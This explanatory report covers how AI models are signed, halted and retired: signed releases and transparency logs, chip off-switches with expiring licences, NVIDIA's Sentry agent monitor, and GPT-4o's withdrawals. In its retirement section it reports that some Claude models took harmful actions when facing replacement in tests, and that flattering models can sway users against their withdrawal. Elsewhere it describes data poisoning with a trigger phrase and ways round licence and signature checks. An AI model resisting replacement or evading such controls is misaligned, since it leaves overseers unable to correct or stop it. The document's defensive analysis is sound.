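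The signing tool computes a hash for each file in the model and puts the file names and hashes into one list. It signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, along with the information needed to check it. According to the tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the user's software first verifies the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the signed ones. The user also has to confirm that the signer is the expected person or company, since an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own name.

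According to OpenSSF, the method works with models of any format and size. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. Very large models take time to hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says the tool may eventually be able to spread this work across several machines or use graphics chips.

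Adoption by 2026 is hard to measure. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the project, and the software company Red Hat has explained how to use it. This is evidence of support from large suppliers, but it doesn't show what share of published models are signed or how many users check a signature before loading a model.

A model signature also lacks TUF's protection against outdated releases. It covers a list of file names and hashes, so users can check who signed the files but not whether a newer release exists. An attacker could supply a genuine signed model from last year that has a known flaw, and it would pass the check. Operators who update models automatically also need version numbers and expiry dates, which they could get by delivering the signed model through TUF.

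Customers who use a model through a provider's website or programming interface can't check the model's signature, because they never receive the files. They depend on the provider to verify the files it loads.

### What a signed release should list

A signature that covers only the weights leaves an attacker plenty to change. A signed release should include at least these other parts:

| Part | What an undetected change could do to the invoice agent |
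|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered pieces a model reads and converts its output back | Corrupt amounts or suppliers' names |
| System prompt | Remove the instruction to hold unusual invoices for a clerk |
| Safety classifiers and their settings | Let through invoices that contain hidden instructions |
| Tool permissions | Raise the payment limit or give the agent access to new accounts |
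| Harness and its settings | Skip the approval step |

The OpenSSF tool signs a list of files, so a vendor can include the prompt and permissions by storing them as files alongside the weights. If a classifier runs on another server, the release can record the classifier's hash, and that server can check it before starting. The harness should also refuse any file not on the list, because an attacker could otherwise add a second prompt without altering the first.

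One signature over the whole release makes it harder to combine parts that nobody has tested together, but it also means whoever can sign new weights can sign new permissions. TUF addresses this through delegation, which lets the targets role authorize another group to sign only certain files. The vendor could let its model team approve weights and tokenizers, and a separate safety team approve permissions and stop settings. A thief with the model team's keys could then replace the model but not loosen the limits on what it may do. The holders of the main targets keys could still override both teams, so those keys need the strongest protection.

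If a file fails the check, a fail-closed harness won't start. This is sensible for an agent that can move money, but it means a damaged disk could stop payments as easily as an attacker could. The operator should keep a spare copy of the last approved release and check it the same way before using it.

### Transparency logs and build provenance

A vendor may not know that somebody has stolen its key, because the thief can use a copy without touching the original. A transparency log, which is a public record of signatures that people can add to but not alter, makes such use visible. Sigstore uses such a log, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the result as "transparent signatures" for models.

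The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash represents the whole log. Altering any old entry would change that final hash, and anyone who had saved the original would notice. The structure also makes it quick to prove that an entry is in the log. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

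Suppose a thief signs a malicious version of the invoice agent in the vendor's name. If customers' machines reject any release without proof of a log entry, the thief has to record the signature in the log. The vendor can search the log every few minutes for signatures under its name and raise an alarm if it finds one it didn't make. Some customers may already have installed the file by then, and the log is of little use if nobody at the vendor checks it. Several independent organisations should also compare the log's final hash, since a dishonest log operator could show different records to different people.

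Build provenance is a signed record of the source code, build system and steps that produced a file. Cline now adds such a record to its releases. A machine that required a record from Cline's own build system would have rejected the unauthorised version of February 2026. Provenance would have been less useful against the tampered Amazon Q release, because the official build system made it from the official repository.

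For a model, the record would have to cover the training code, the data and any earlier model the developer started from. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper by the industry group CoSAI, says the OpenSSF tool is meant to support signed provenance in future releases.

The record would also be harder to check than one for ordinary software. An outsider can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result, but training a large model again would cost millions of dollars and probably produce slightly different weights.

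### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved exactly these files, but not that their content is good. OpenAI itself chose to release the GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering, so a signature on that update would have been valid.

A signature also doesn't show that the build was clean. Uptane explicitly doesn't cover malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the build system, and recommends using it with other tools. TUF can't protect the first installation, so if a customer downloads a fake client with an attacker's root keys, that client will accept the attacker's updates as valid.

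An attacker may also be able to poison an AI model's training data by adding examples that teach the model a hidden fault. The examples might teach the invoice agent to approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. The developer would train the model, see nothing wrong and sign the weights. Every hash would match, because nobody had changed the files after training.

Signed provenance records could show which data set the developer used, but not whether every example in it was harmless. A staged rollout might also miss the fault, since the phrase may never appear in an invoice until the attacker sends one containing it. Once somebody discovered the poisoned data, the signed records would help the vendor find every release trained on it and every customer who had installed those releases.

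Operators can require a signed test report along with the files. The invoice agent's harness might reject any release that doesn't come with a report, signed by a separate testing team, showing that the release passed the duplicate-invoice tests and a shutdown drill. The signature would identify who ran the tests, but the company would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough.

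## Chips that stop unless their authorization is renewed

A chip could require new permission at regular intervals and stop when the permission runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this requirement into AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. An update system, by contrast, checks a release once, before installing it, and the release can then run indefinitely.

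The proposal targets stolen and smuggled chips. Nobody can reliably send a stop command to a chip in an unknown location, especially if its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. Petrie therefore chose a fail-closed design, in which a chip stops unless it has recently received permission to continue.

### How a chip gets permission to run

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has some usage allowance left. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. Raising it involves an outside authorizer, such as a regulator:

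1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends the licence back.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its circuitry, and checks that the licence is for the current nonce.
4. If both checks succeed, the block adds a specified amount to its allowance.
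5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation. At zero it stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose a block generates the nonce 4821 on Monday and receives a licence for it. On Tuesday the authorizer refuses to renew. The owner still has Monday's licence, and its signature is valid, but the block has since generated the nonce 7350 and rejects the old licence. If the owner changes the nonce in the licence to 7350, the signature no longer matches. Real nonces would be 128 bits long. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

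Numbering the licences would also stop a chip from accepting old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. Such a chip needs memory that survives a loss of power, whereas Petrie's main design needs a trustworthy source of random numbers. He suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that one weakness doesn't defeat them all.

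### What engineers have built so far

Petrie presents a design and size estimates, but no prototype or simulation. The main components are well known. Other engineers have developed signature-checking circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and a random number generator needs about 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. Nobody has shown that a manufacturer can fit thousands of blocks into a commercial accelerator without creating faults that stop legitimate work.

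In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware measures on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rate a broader list of measures that governments could use in a coordinated halt.

| Measure | Rating by Ansari | Rating by Barnett and colleagues |
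|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable | High readiness |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Currently deployable | Not listed |
| Limiting connections between chips from outside the chips | Near-term | High readiness, as one of several data-centre controls |
| Off-switches and similar controls inside chips | Requires R&D | Low readiness |
| Requiring several parties' keys to start a training run | Speculative | Not listed |

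"Requires R&D" and "low readiness" both mean roughly that a measure is plausible but has no working prototype. A government that wanted to halt an AI system soon would therefore have to rely on data-centre operators and inspectors. Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres, but they are unsure that a shutdown would be technically feasible if the system had spread to personal computers. Off-switches in accelerators wouldn't help with ordinary computers that lack those chips.

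Existing security features could provide a weaker version sooner. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes enforcing licences through firmware, the basic software stored on a chip. The H100 already checks the signature on its firmware and counts its own operations. But a firmware design relies on a few components, so an attacker who defeats one may unlock the whole chip.

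### How long a licence should last

Suppose a licence lasts for a time T and the chip renews it just as it expires. If the authorizer revokes permission at a random moment, the chip keeps running for up to T, and T/2 on average. A shorter licence therefore stops a revoked chip sooner, but it also stops legitimate chips sooner if the licence service fails.

If renewals are spread evenly over time, an outage of length D stops a fraction D/T of the chips by its end, or all of them if D is longer than T. The table compares a six-hour outage with a ten-day blockade, in which an attacker cuts users off from the licence service.

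| Licence length | Longest run after revocation | Average run after revocation | Chips stopped after a six-hour outage | Chips stopped after a ten-day blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 25% | All |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% | 33% |

If an outage lasts D and each licence lasts T, the average chip loses D − T/2 of working time when D is longer than T, and D²/(2T) when it is shorter. In a six-hour outage, the average loss is five and a half hours with one-hour licences and a minute and a half with 30-day licences.

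Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. That seems reasonable for a data centre, where staff can cut the power if they need to stop the chips sooner. The expiring licence is then mainly useful against chips that nobody can find. A 30-day licence would be a poor defence against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over in five days.

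Chips could also renew their licences early. If they do so when half the licence period T is left, every chip can survive an outage of T/2, but a revoked chip keeps running for three-quarters of T on average.

Petrie's allowance counts operations rather than hours, so these calculations assume that chips run at a constant speed. A revoked chip with a 30-day allowance could run for 300 days at a tenth of its normal speed, though it would do no more work in total. An owner might also try to stockpile licences, since each one adds to the allowance and Petrie specifies no upper limit. To prevent this, the authorizer would need to track how much it had granted, or the block would need to cap the allowance.

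Long licences don't protect against power cuts either. Restarting a data centre resets every chip's allowance to zero, so all the chips need new licences at once. If the emergency that cut the power has also disabled the licence service, the chips stay off.

An expiring licence can also stop a chip in the middle of a task, leaving the wider system in an unsafe state. The operator would need software that monitors the allowance and saves or transfers work before the allowance runs out. Ansari describes a gentler scheme in which an unlicensed chip keeps 1 percent of its performance. That might be enough to save files, but not to keep a busy service running.

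### NVIDIA's objection

In May 2025 members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to include technology for detecting smuggling. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill left open the possibility of requiring remote kill switches later, and Chinese officials alleged that NVIDIA's chips already had backdoors.

NVIDIA denied this and rejected kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls.

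Petrie's design answers part of this objection. The design doesn't have to be secret, the chip holds no secret key for an attacker to extract, and breaking one block doesn't unlock the others. But all the chips would still depend on the authorizer, which would be a single point of failure outside them. The parking-brake comparison understates the problem, because Petrie's chip stops if the authorizer does nothing. NVIDIA notes that its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where such a stop could be dangerous. A law could exempt these uses, but that would give smugglers a reason to seek out exempt chips.

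### Stolen keys, tampering and old chips

Anyone who steals the authorizer's private key can issue unlimited licences. Petrie would require several parties to sign together, as The Update Framework does, and use different keys for different batches of chips. Recovering from a theft would be harder than in The Update Framework, however, because the authorizer couldn't replace the public keys built into the chips. The thief's licences would work for as long as the chips did.

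Losing the key would be just as serious, because the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key.

An owner with physical access to a chip can also try to alter it. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so an expensive attack on a single chip would not defeat the system. To defeat it, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them.

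Ansari is more cautious and thinks the planned 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against attacks that induce errors. He expects that states could alter individual chips but not thousands of them, and he considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture more dangerous because it would affect a whole production run. He proposes a standard that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find, which is much more realistic than making tampering impossible.

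Chips already in use have no security blocks. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, older chips would provide less than 4 percent of the total after four years. But they would still have as much computing power as all chips had when off-switches were introduced, so their owners could still run any model that was possible then.

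### Who could refuse to renew

An authorizer that can stop dangerous chips can also stop a rival's chips, or those of a country in a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would hold most of the power. Petrie leaves open who should decide and on what grounds. A law could limit the authorizer's discretion, but a foreign chip owner might have no court to appeal to.

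Sharing the power among several governments helps less than it might seem, because the chips stop when the governments fail to agree. If five governments hold keys and all must sign, any one can stop every chip by withholding its signature. If three signatures are enough, it takes three governments to block renewal, but three can also keep a dangerous system running over the objections of the other two. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details of such an arrangement, including what happens when a government doesn't respond.

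### Expiring permission in software

Software can apply the same principle at much lower cost. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares controls on running AI models with Ansari's hardware measures and lists a suspend function in the platform as the counterpart of an off-switch in the chip. An operator can suspend one agent this way, whereas Petrie's basic design stops everything on a chip. Petrie mentions licences for particular models only as future work.

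Expiring credentials are the simplest example, and Petrie's idea of counting operations could improve them. The company with the invoice agent could ask its bank for a token that is valid for one hour or 50 payments, whichever comes first. If a clerk noticed a fault and refused to renew the token, the agent could make at most 50 more payments.

Renewal has to depend on something other than the agent. If the harness renews the token automatically whenever the agent is running, the expiry date adds almost no protection. The company could instead have a separate program check the latest payments for duplicates before renewing the token.

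These software controls are enough when the computer's owner wants them to work, so the argument for putting an off-switch in the chip is that some owners don't.

### NVIDIA Sentry

In September 2026 NVIDIA announced Sentry, a system for monitoring and stopping AI agents. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the popular term "kill switch" in its headline, but says that Sentry is not a universal off switch.

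Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit that is separate from the processor running the agent. In NVIDIA's reference design, BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to the model (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry inspects the traffic between them, decides which requests to allow, and examines the memory of the agent's environment for signs of attack or misbehaviour. It doesn't rely on the agent's reports of its own actions. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain a threat within milliseconds and keeps records that reveal tampering.

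This is consistent with NVIDIA's position in 2025, because the operator controls Sentry. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that the operator sets the rules and that the mechanism is not part of the graphics chip. Sentry would not help a government stop a smuggled chip, because the new owner could run the chip without it. Sentry also requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Operators without a BlueField can still use OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for restricting what agents may do.

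Sentry also differs from Petrie's off-switch in what triggers a stop. NVIDIA says Sentry intervenes when an agent breaks a rule or behaves suspiciously, so an agent whose misconduct goes undetected keeps running. For example, if the rules allow the invoice agent to pay approved suppliers, Sentry might not flag a duplicate payment. An operator could catch some of these failures by also requiring renewal at the gateway, which would cut the agent off from the model unless a clerk had approved its recent work.

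## Retiring a model: GPT-4o, preserved weights and reused names

An operator who retires a model doesn't plan to restart it. Retirement can therefore be slower than an emergency halt, and it should be, because the operator first has to find out who relies on the model and what they will use instead. OpenAI skipped that step when it withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and it reversed the withdrawal within days.

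### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After many users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model again.

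On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that its newer models now had the warmth and customisation options that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a day with 300 million users, that would be 300,000 people. If the figure covers all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

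Companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models do so through its programming interface (API), where GPT-4o stayed available for longer:

| Where people used GPT-4o | Announced | Ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first withdrawal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest | November 2025 | Mid-February 2026 | About three months |
| ChatGPT, second withdrawal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
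| API, dated versions from August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers also kept GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers configure for particular tasks.

### How users' dependence reversed a retirement

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13 percent described practical dependence, such as a business built around GPT-4o's way of writing. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment, and 6 percent did both.

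Some users' complaints were practical. They had spent a long time learning which prompts worked with GPT-4o, and much of that effort was useless with GPT-5. Other complaints were emotional, which surprised many observers. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Lai also found that posts about losing the choice of model were more likely to present the protest as a matter of users' rights. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by keeping GPT-4o available alongside GPT-5 for a few months. The evidence is limited because the posts came from only 381 accounts and people often exaggerate in public posts.

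A small group can still reverse a retirement. Each person who depends on the old model loses a lot and so has a strong reason to complain. Retiring it mainly frees computing power and staff time, and that benefit is spread thinly over everyone else.

This is a safety problem if the model is dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the model planning it, because training models to earn users' approval tends to produce models that users defend.

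Operators should therefore decide in advance which retirements users can delay. Protest is a good reason to postpone a routine retirement, but not to keep a model running after the operator has found a serious danger in it. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for its API, where minimum notice periods don't apply if safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal.

Wu, who studied 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, argues that developers should treat users' experience as evidence about whether a new model really replaces the old one. OpenAI says it used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It reversed only the first withdrawal of GPT-4o, and it's hard to tell how much of the difference was due to better replacements, the short notice period or the smaller number of remaining users.

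### What notice periods and fixed names do for users

A notice period gives customers time to test a replacement. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. GPT-5 is getting six months before its shutdown in December 2026. The dated versions of GPT-4o are getting about three, and OpenAI does not explain why in its notice.

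Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 23 November 2026 it gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5. A company whose invoice agent runs on that model has to test a replacement while closing its accounts for the year.

Before a model is retired, fixed version names protect customers from unexpected changes. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 always refers to the same version, so a company that has tested its agent with it won't get a different one without asking for it. The name chatgpt-4o-latest referred to whichever version ChatGPT was using, so its behaviour could change from one day to the next.

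A version without a fixed name is also easier to lose. Wu notes that in March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's GPT-4o to a dated version. It never did, so customers lost access to the later GPT-4o when OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest. Shutting down a model also makes research that used it harder to repeat. Wu classified the #keep4o posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027.

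Products handle a model's final day differently. Anthropic's API answers requests for a retired model with an error, so an agent that nobody has updated stops (fail-closed). ChatGPT automatically moves conversations and custom GPTs to a newer model (fail-open). Automatic replacement is convenient for conversation, but an error is safer for an agent that pays bills, because otherwise an untested model would start making payments.

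An email about the retirement may go to an employee who left years ago, so OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read. A company can then have its harness warn staff three months ahead. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service have to check separately, since Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own dates. Customers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model (trained it further for their own purposes) lose their version when OpenAI shuts down the model it is based on.

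### Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- Safety: in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
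- Users: some people value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Research: scientists can still learn from older models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Model welfare: models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published guidance for users.

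The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias the answers. The safety argument is that a model that has learned that Anthropic keeps its weights might have less reason to resist replacement, but Anthropic offers no experiment showing that the promise changes how models behave.

Preserving weights has benefits for research and rollback that don't depend on what models prefer, and storage is cheap. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes. If storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, one copy costs $600 a year. Keeping the model ready to answer questions might take 16 accelerators at $3 an hour each, or about $420,000 a year even if nobody uses it. These prices are assumptions, but they show why a company might preserve every model and still withdraw most of them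 from service.

Readers of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether Anthropic should occasionally restart old models. One commenter expected this to cost almost as much as running them continuously, while another thought the computing cost would be negligible. On the assumptions above, restarting for one day a month would cost about $14,000 a year, plus staff time. Restarts would also test whether the archived copy still works.

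Anthropic has since gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its website and, on request, to API customers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company also gave the model a newsletter, after it expressed an interest during its interview in sharing its "musings". Staff review the essays before posting them. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, and in 2026 it retired several more, including Opus 4 in June and Sonnet 4.5 in November.

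### Keeping or deleting the weights

A company that keeps a retired model's weights can return to the model if its replacement is worse. It can also investigate faults discovered later. If someone discovers in 2028 that an attacker poisoned a data set in 2025, engineers can test the models trained on it only if those models still exist. However, stored weights can be stolen, and a thief could run them without the safety classifiers that protected the model in service.

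| Choice | What it allows later | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running for some users | Continued use and research | People exploit known weaknesses, and costs continue |
| Store the weights offline | Rollback, investigation and research | Somebody steals the weights, or the copy becomes unreadable |
| Delete every copy | Nothing that requires the model | The company discovers too late that it needed the model |

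For most models, offline storage seems best. The company can encrypt the weights and divide control of the key among several people, so that one dishonest employee can't decrypt them alone. If it later decides to delete the model, it can destroy every copy of the key, which makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. It still has to find any unencrypted copies on the servers that used to run the model.

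Theft of most models also becomes less harmful over time, since newer models that anyone can download may match them. The exception is a model with a rare and dangerous ability, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. The case for deletion is strongest for such a model, provided investigators have finished with it.

Sometimes a regulator makes a developer delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos.

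A similar order would override a voluntary promise like Anthropic's. To comply, a developer needs records of which models it built from the data. Deletion orders can also conflict with the need for evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require a company to preserve the weights of a model it had to halt. A regulator that wants a model deleted should first decide whether anyone still needs to examine it.

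### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can delete a model only if it controls every copy. Removing published weights from Hugging Face stops new downloads there, but existing copies keep working without contact with the developer, and people may already have uploaded copies elsewhere.

The developer can warn users, publish a list of withdrawn versions and ask hosting platforms to remove copies. Cooperative users will respond, but a person who wants to keep using the model can ignore the list. Users also often fine-tune or compress published models, which changes the files' hashes, so a list of hashes won't identify the altered copies.

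Publishing a retired model's weights would satisfy many people who want to keep using it, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model if someone later found a serious danger. The developer therefore has to test the model's safety before publication, including what it can do after someone removes its safeguards.

### When a stranger takes over a model's name

Retirement can create a security problem even if the old model was harmless. Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's name and the model's name, and much software downloads models using those two names alone. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a publisher deleted its account, someone else could register its name.

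Suppose the invoice agent uses a small model from Hugging Face to read scanned bills. The publisher goes out of business and deletes its account. If a stranger takes over the name and publishes another model under it, the agent's harness may download the stranger's model the next time it starts. The new model could misread amounts, or its files could contain malicious code.

The danger is harder to notice if the publisher has moved its models to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Customers' software keeps working, so they have no obvious reason to update it. The redirect ends if someone else takes over the old name.

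Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the problem on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could take over. They did not report any real attacks of this kind. After they notified Google in February 2025, it began checking its catalogue daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking deployment of those models. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

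They recommend that users specify an exact version, using an identifier tied to the files' contents, so that the download fails if a stranger has reused the name for a different model. For important systems, they advise keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage, although staff then have to install any later fixes themselves. Companies should also search their software for old model names, including in default settings and documentation.

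A signature check would help too, since a stranger who takes over the publisher's deleted name still doesn't have its signing key. The simplest remedy is for platforms never to reassign deleted names. Until they do this, a publisher that stops releasing models should keep its account open.

### A retirement procedure

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent wants to retire an old version that runs on the vendor's own model. If the version were dangerous, the vendor would halt it first and deal with the rest afterwards. For a routine retirement, it can go through eight steps in order:

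1. List the dependents. Usage records, such as the export Anthropic offers by key and model, show which customers and programs still send requests. The vendor should also look for fine-tuned versions, copies at cloud hosts and other agents that use this one's output. Records from the last month will miss a program that runs once a year, so the vendor should look back at least that far. A planned one-hour outage may reveal others.
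2. Announce the retirement. The notice should give the date, the reason and a recommended replacement. The vendor should email it, publish it and make the date readable by software. The notice period should include at least one month-end, when customers' accounts departments do work that an ordinary week doesn't test.
3. Move the users. Customers run both versions on the same old invoices and examine every difference before switching. The old version should stay available until the announced date, so that customers can return to it if the new one fails.
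4. Revoke the credentials. This includes the old version's bank tokens, email passwords and keys to the model. Revoking them before cancelling tasks means that any task staff overlook will fail instead of making a payment.
5. Cancel scheduled tasks. Staff use their own accounts to cancel reports, reminders and payments already waiting at the bank, or transfer them to the new version.
6. Reserve the names. The vendor keeps its publisher account, the old model's name and any web domain the agent used. The agent's email address needs the same protection, because suppliers may keep sending invoices to it for years.
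7. Archive or delete. An archive should hold the complete release, not only the weights, or the vendor may be unable to reproduce what the agent did. If the vendor deletes the model, it should wait until customers have used the new version for several months, and ask cloud hosts to confirm that they have deleted their copies.
8. Verify. Staff send a request to the old version and confirm that it fails, then try the revoked credentials. They restore the archive on an isolated computer and check that the model gives the same answers to a set of saved questions. As after an emergency halt, they keep watching until the longest schedule has passed, which for a year-end report could take twelve months.
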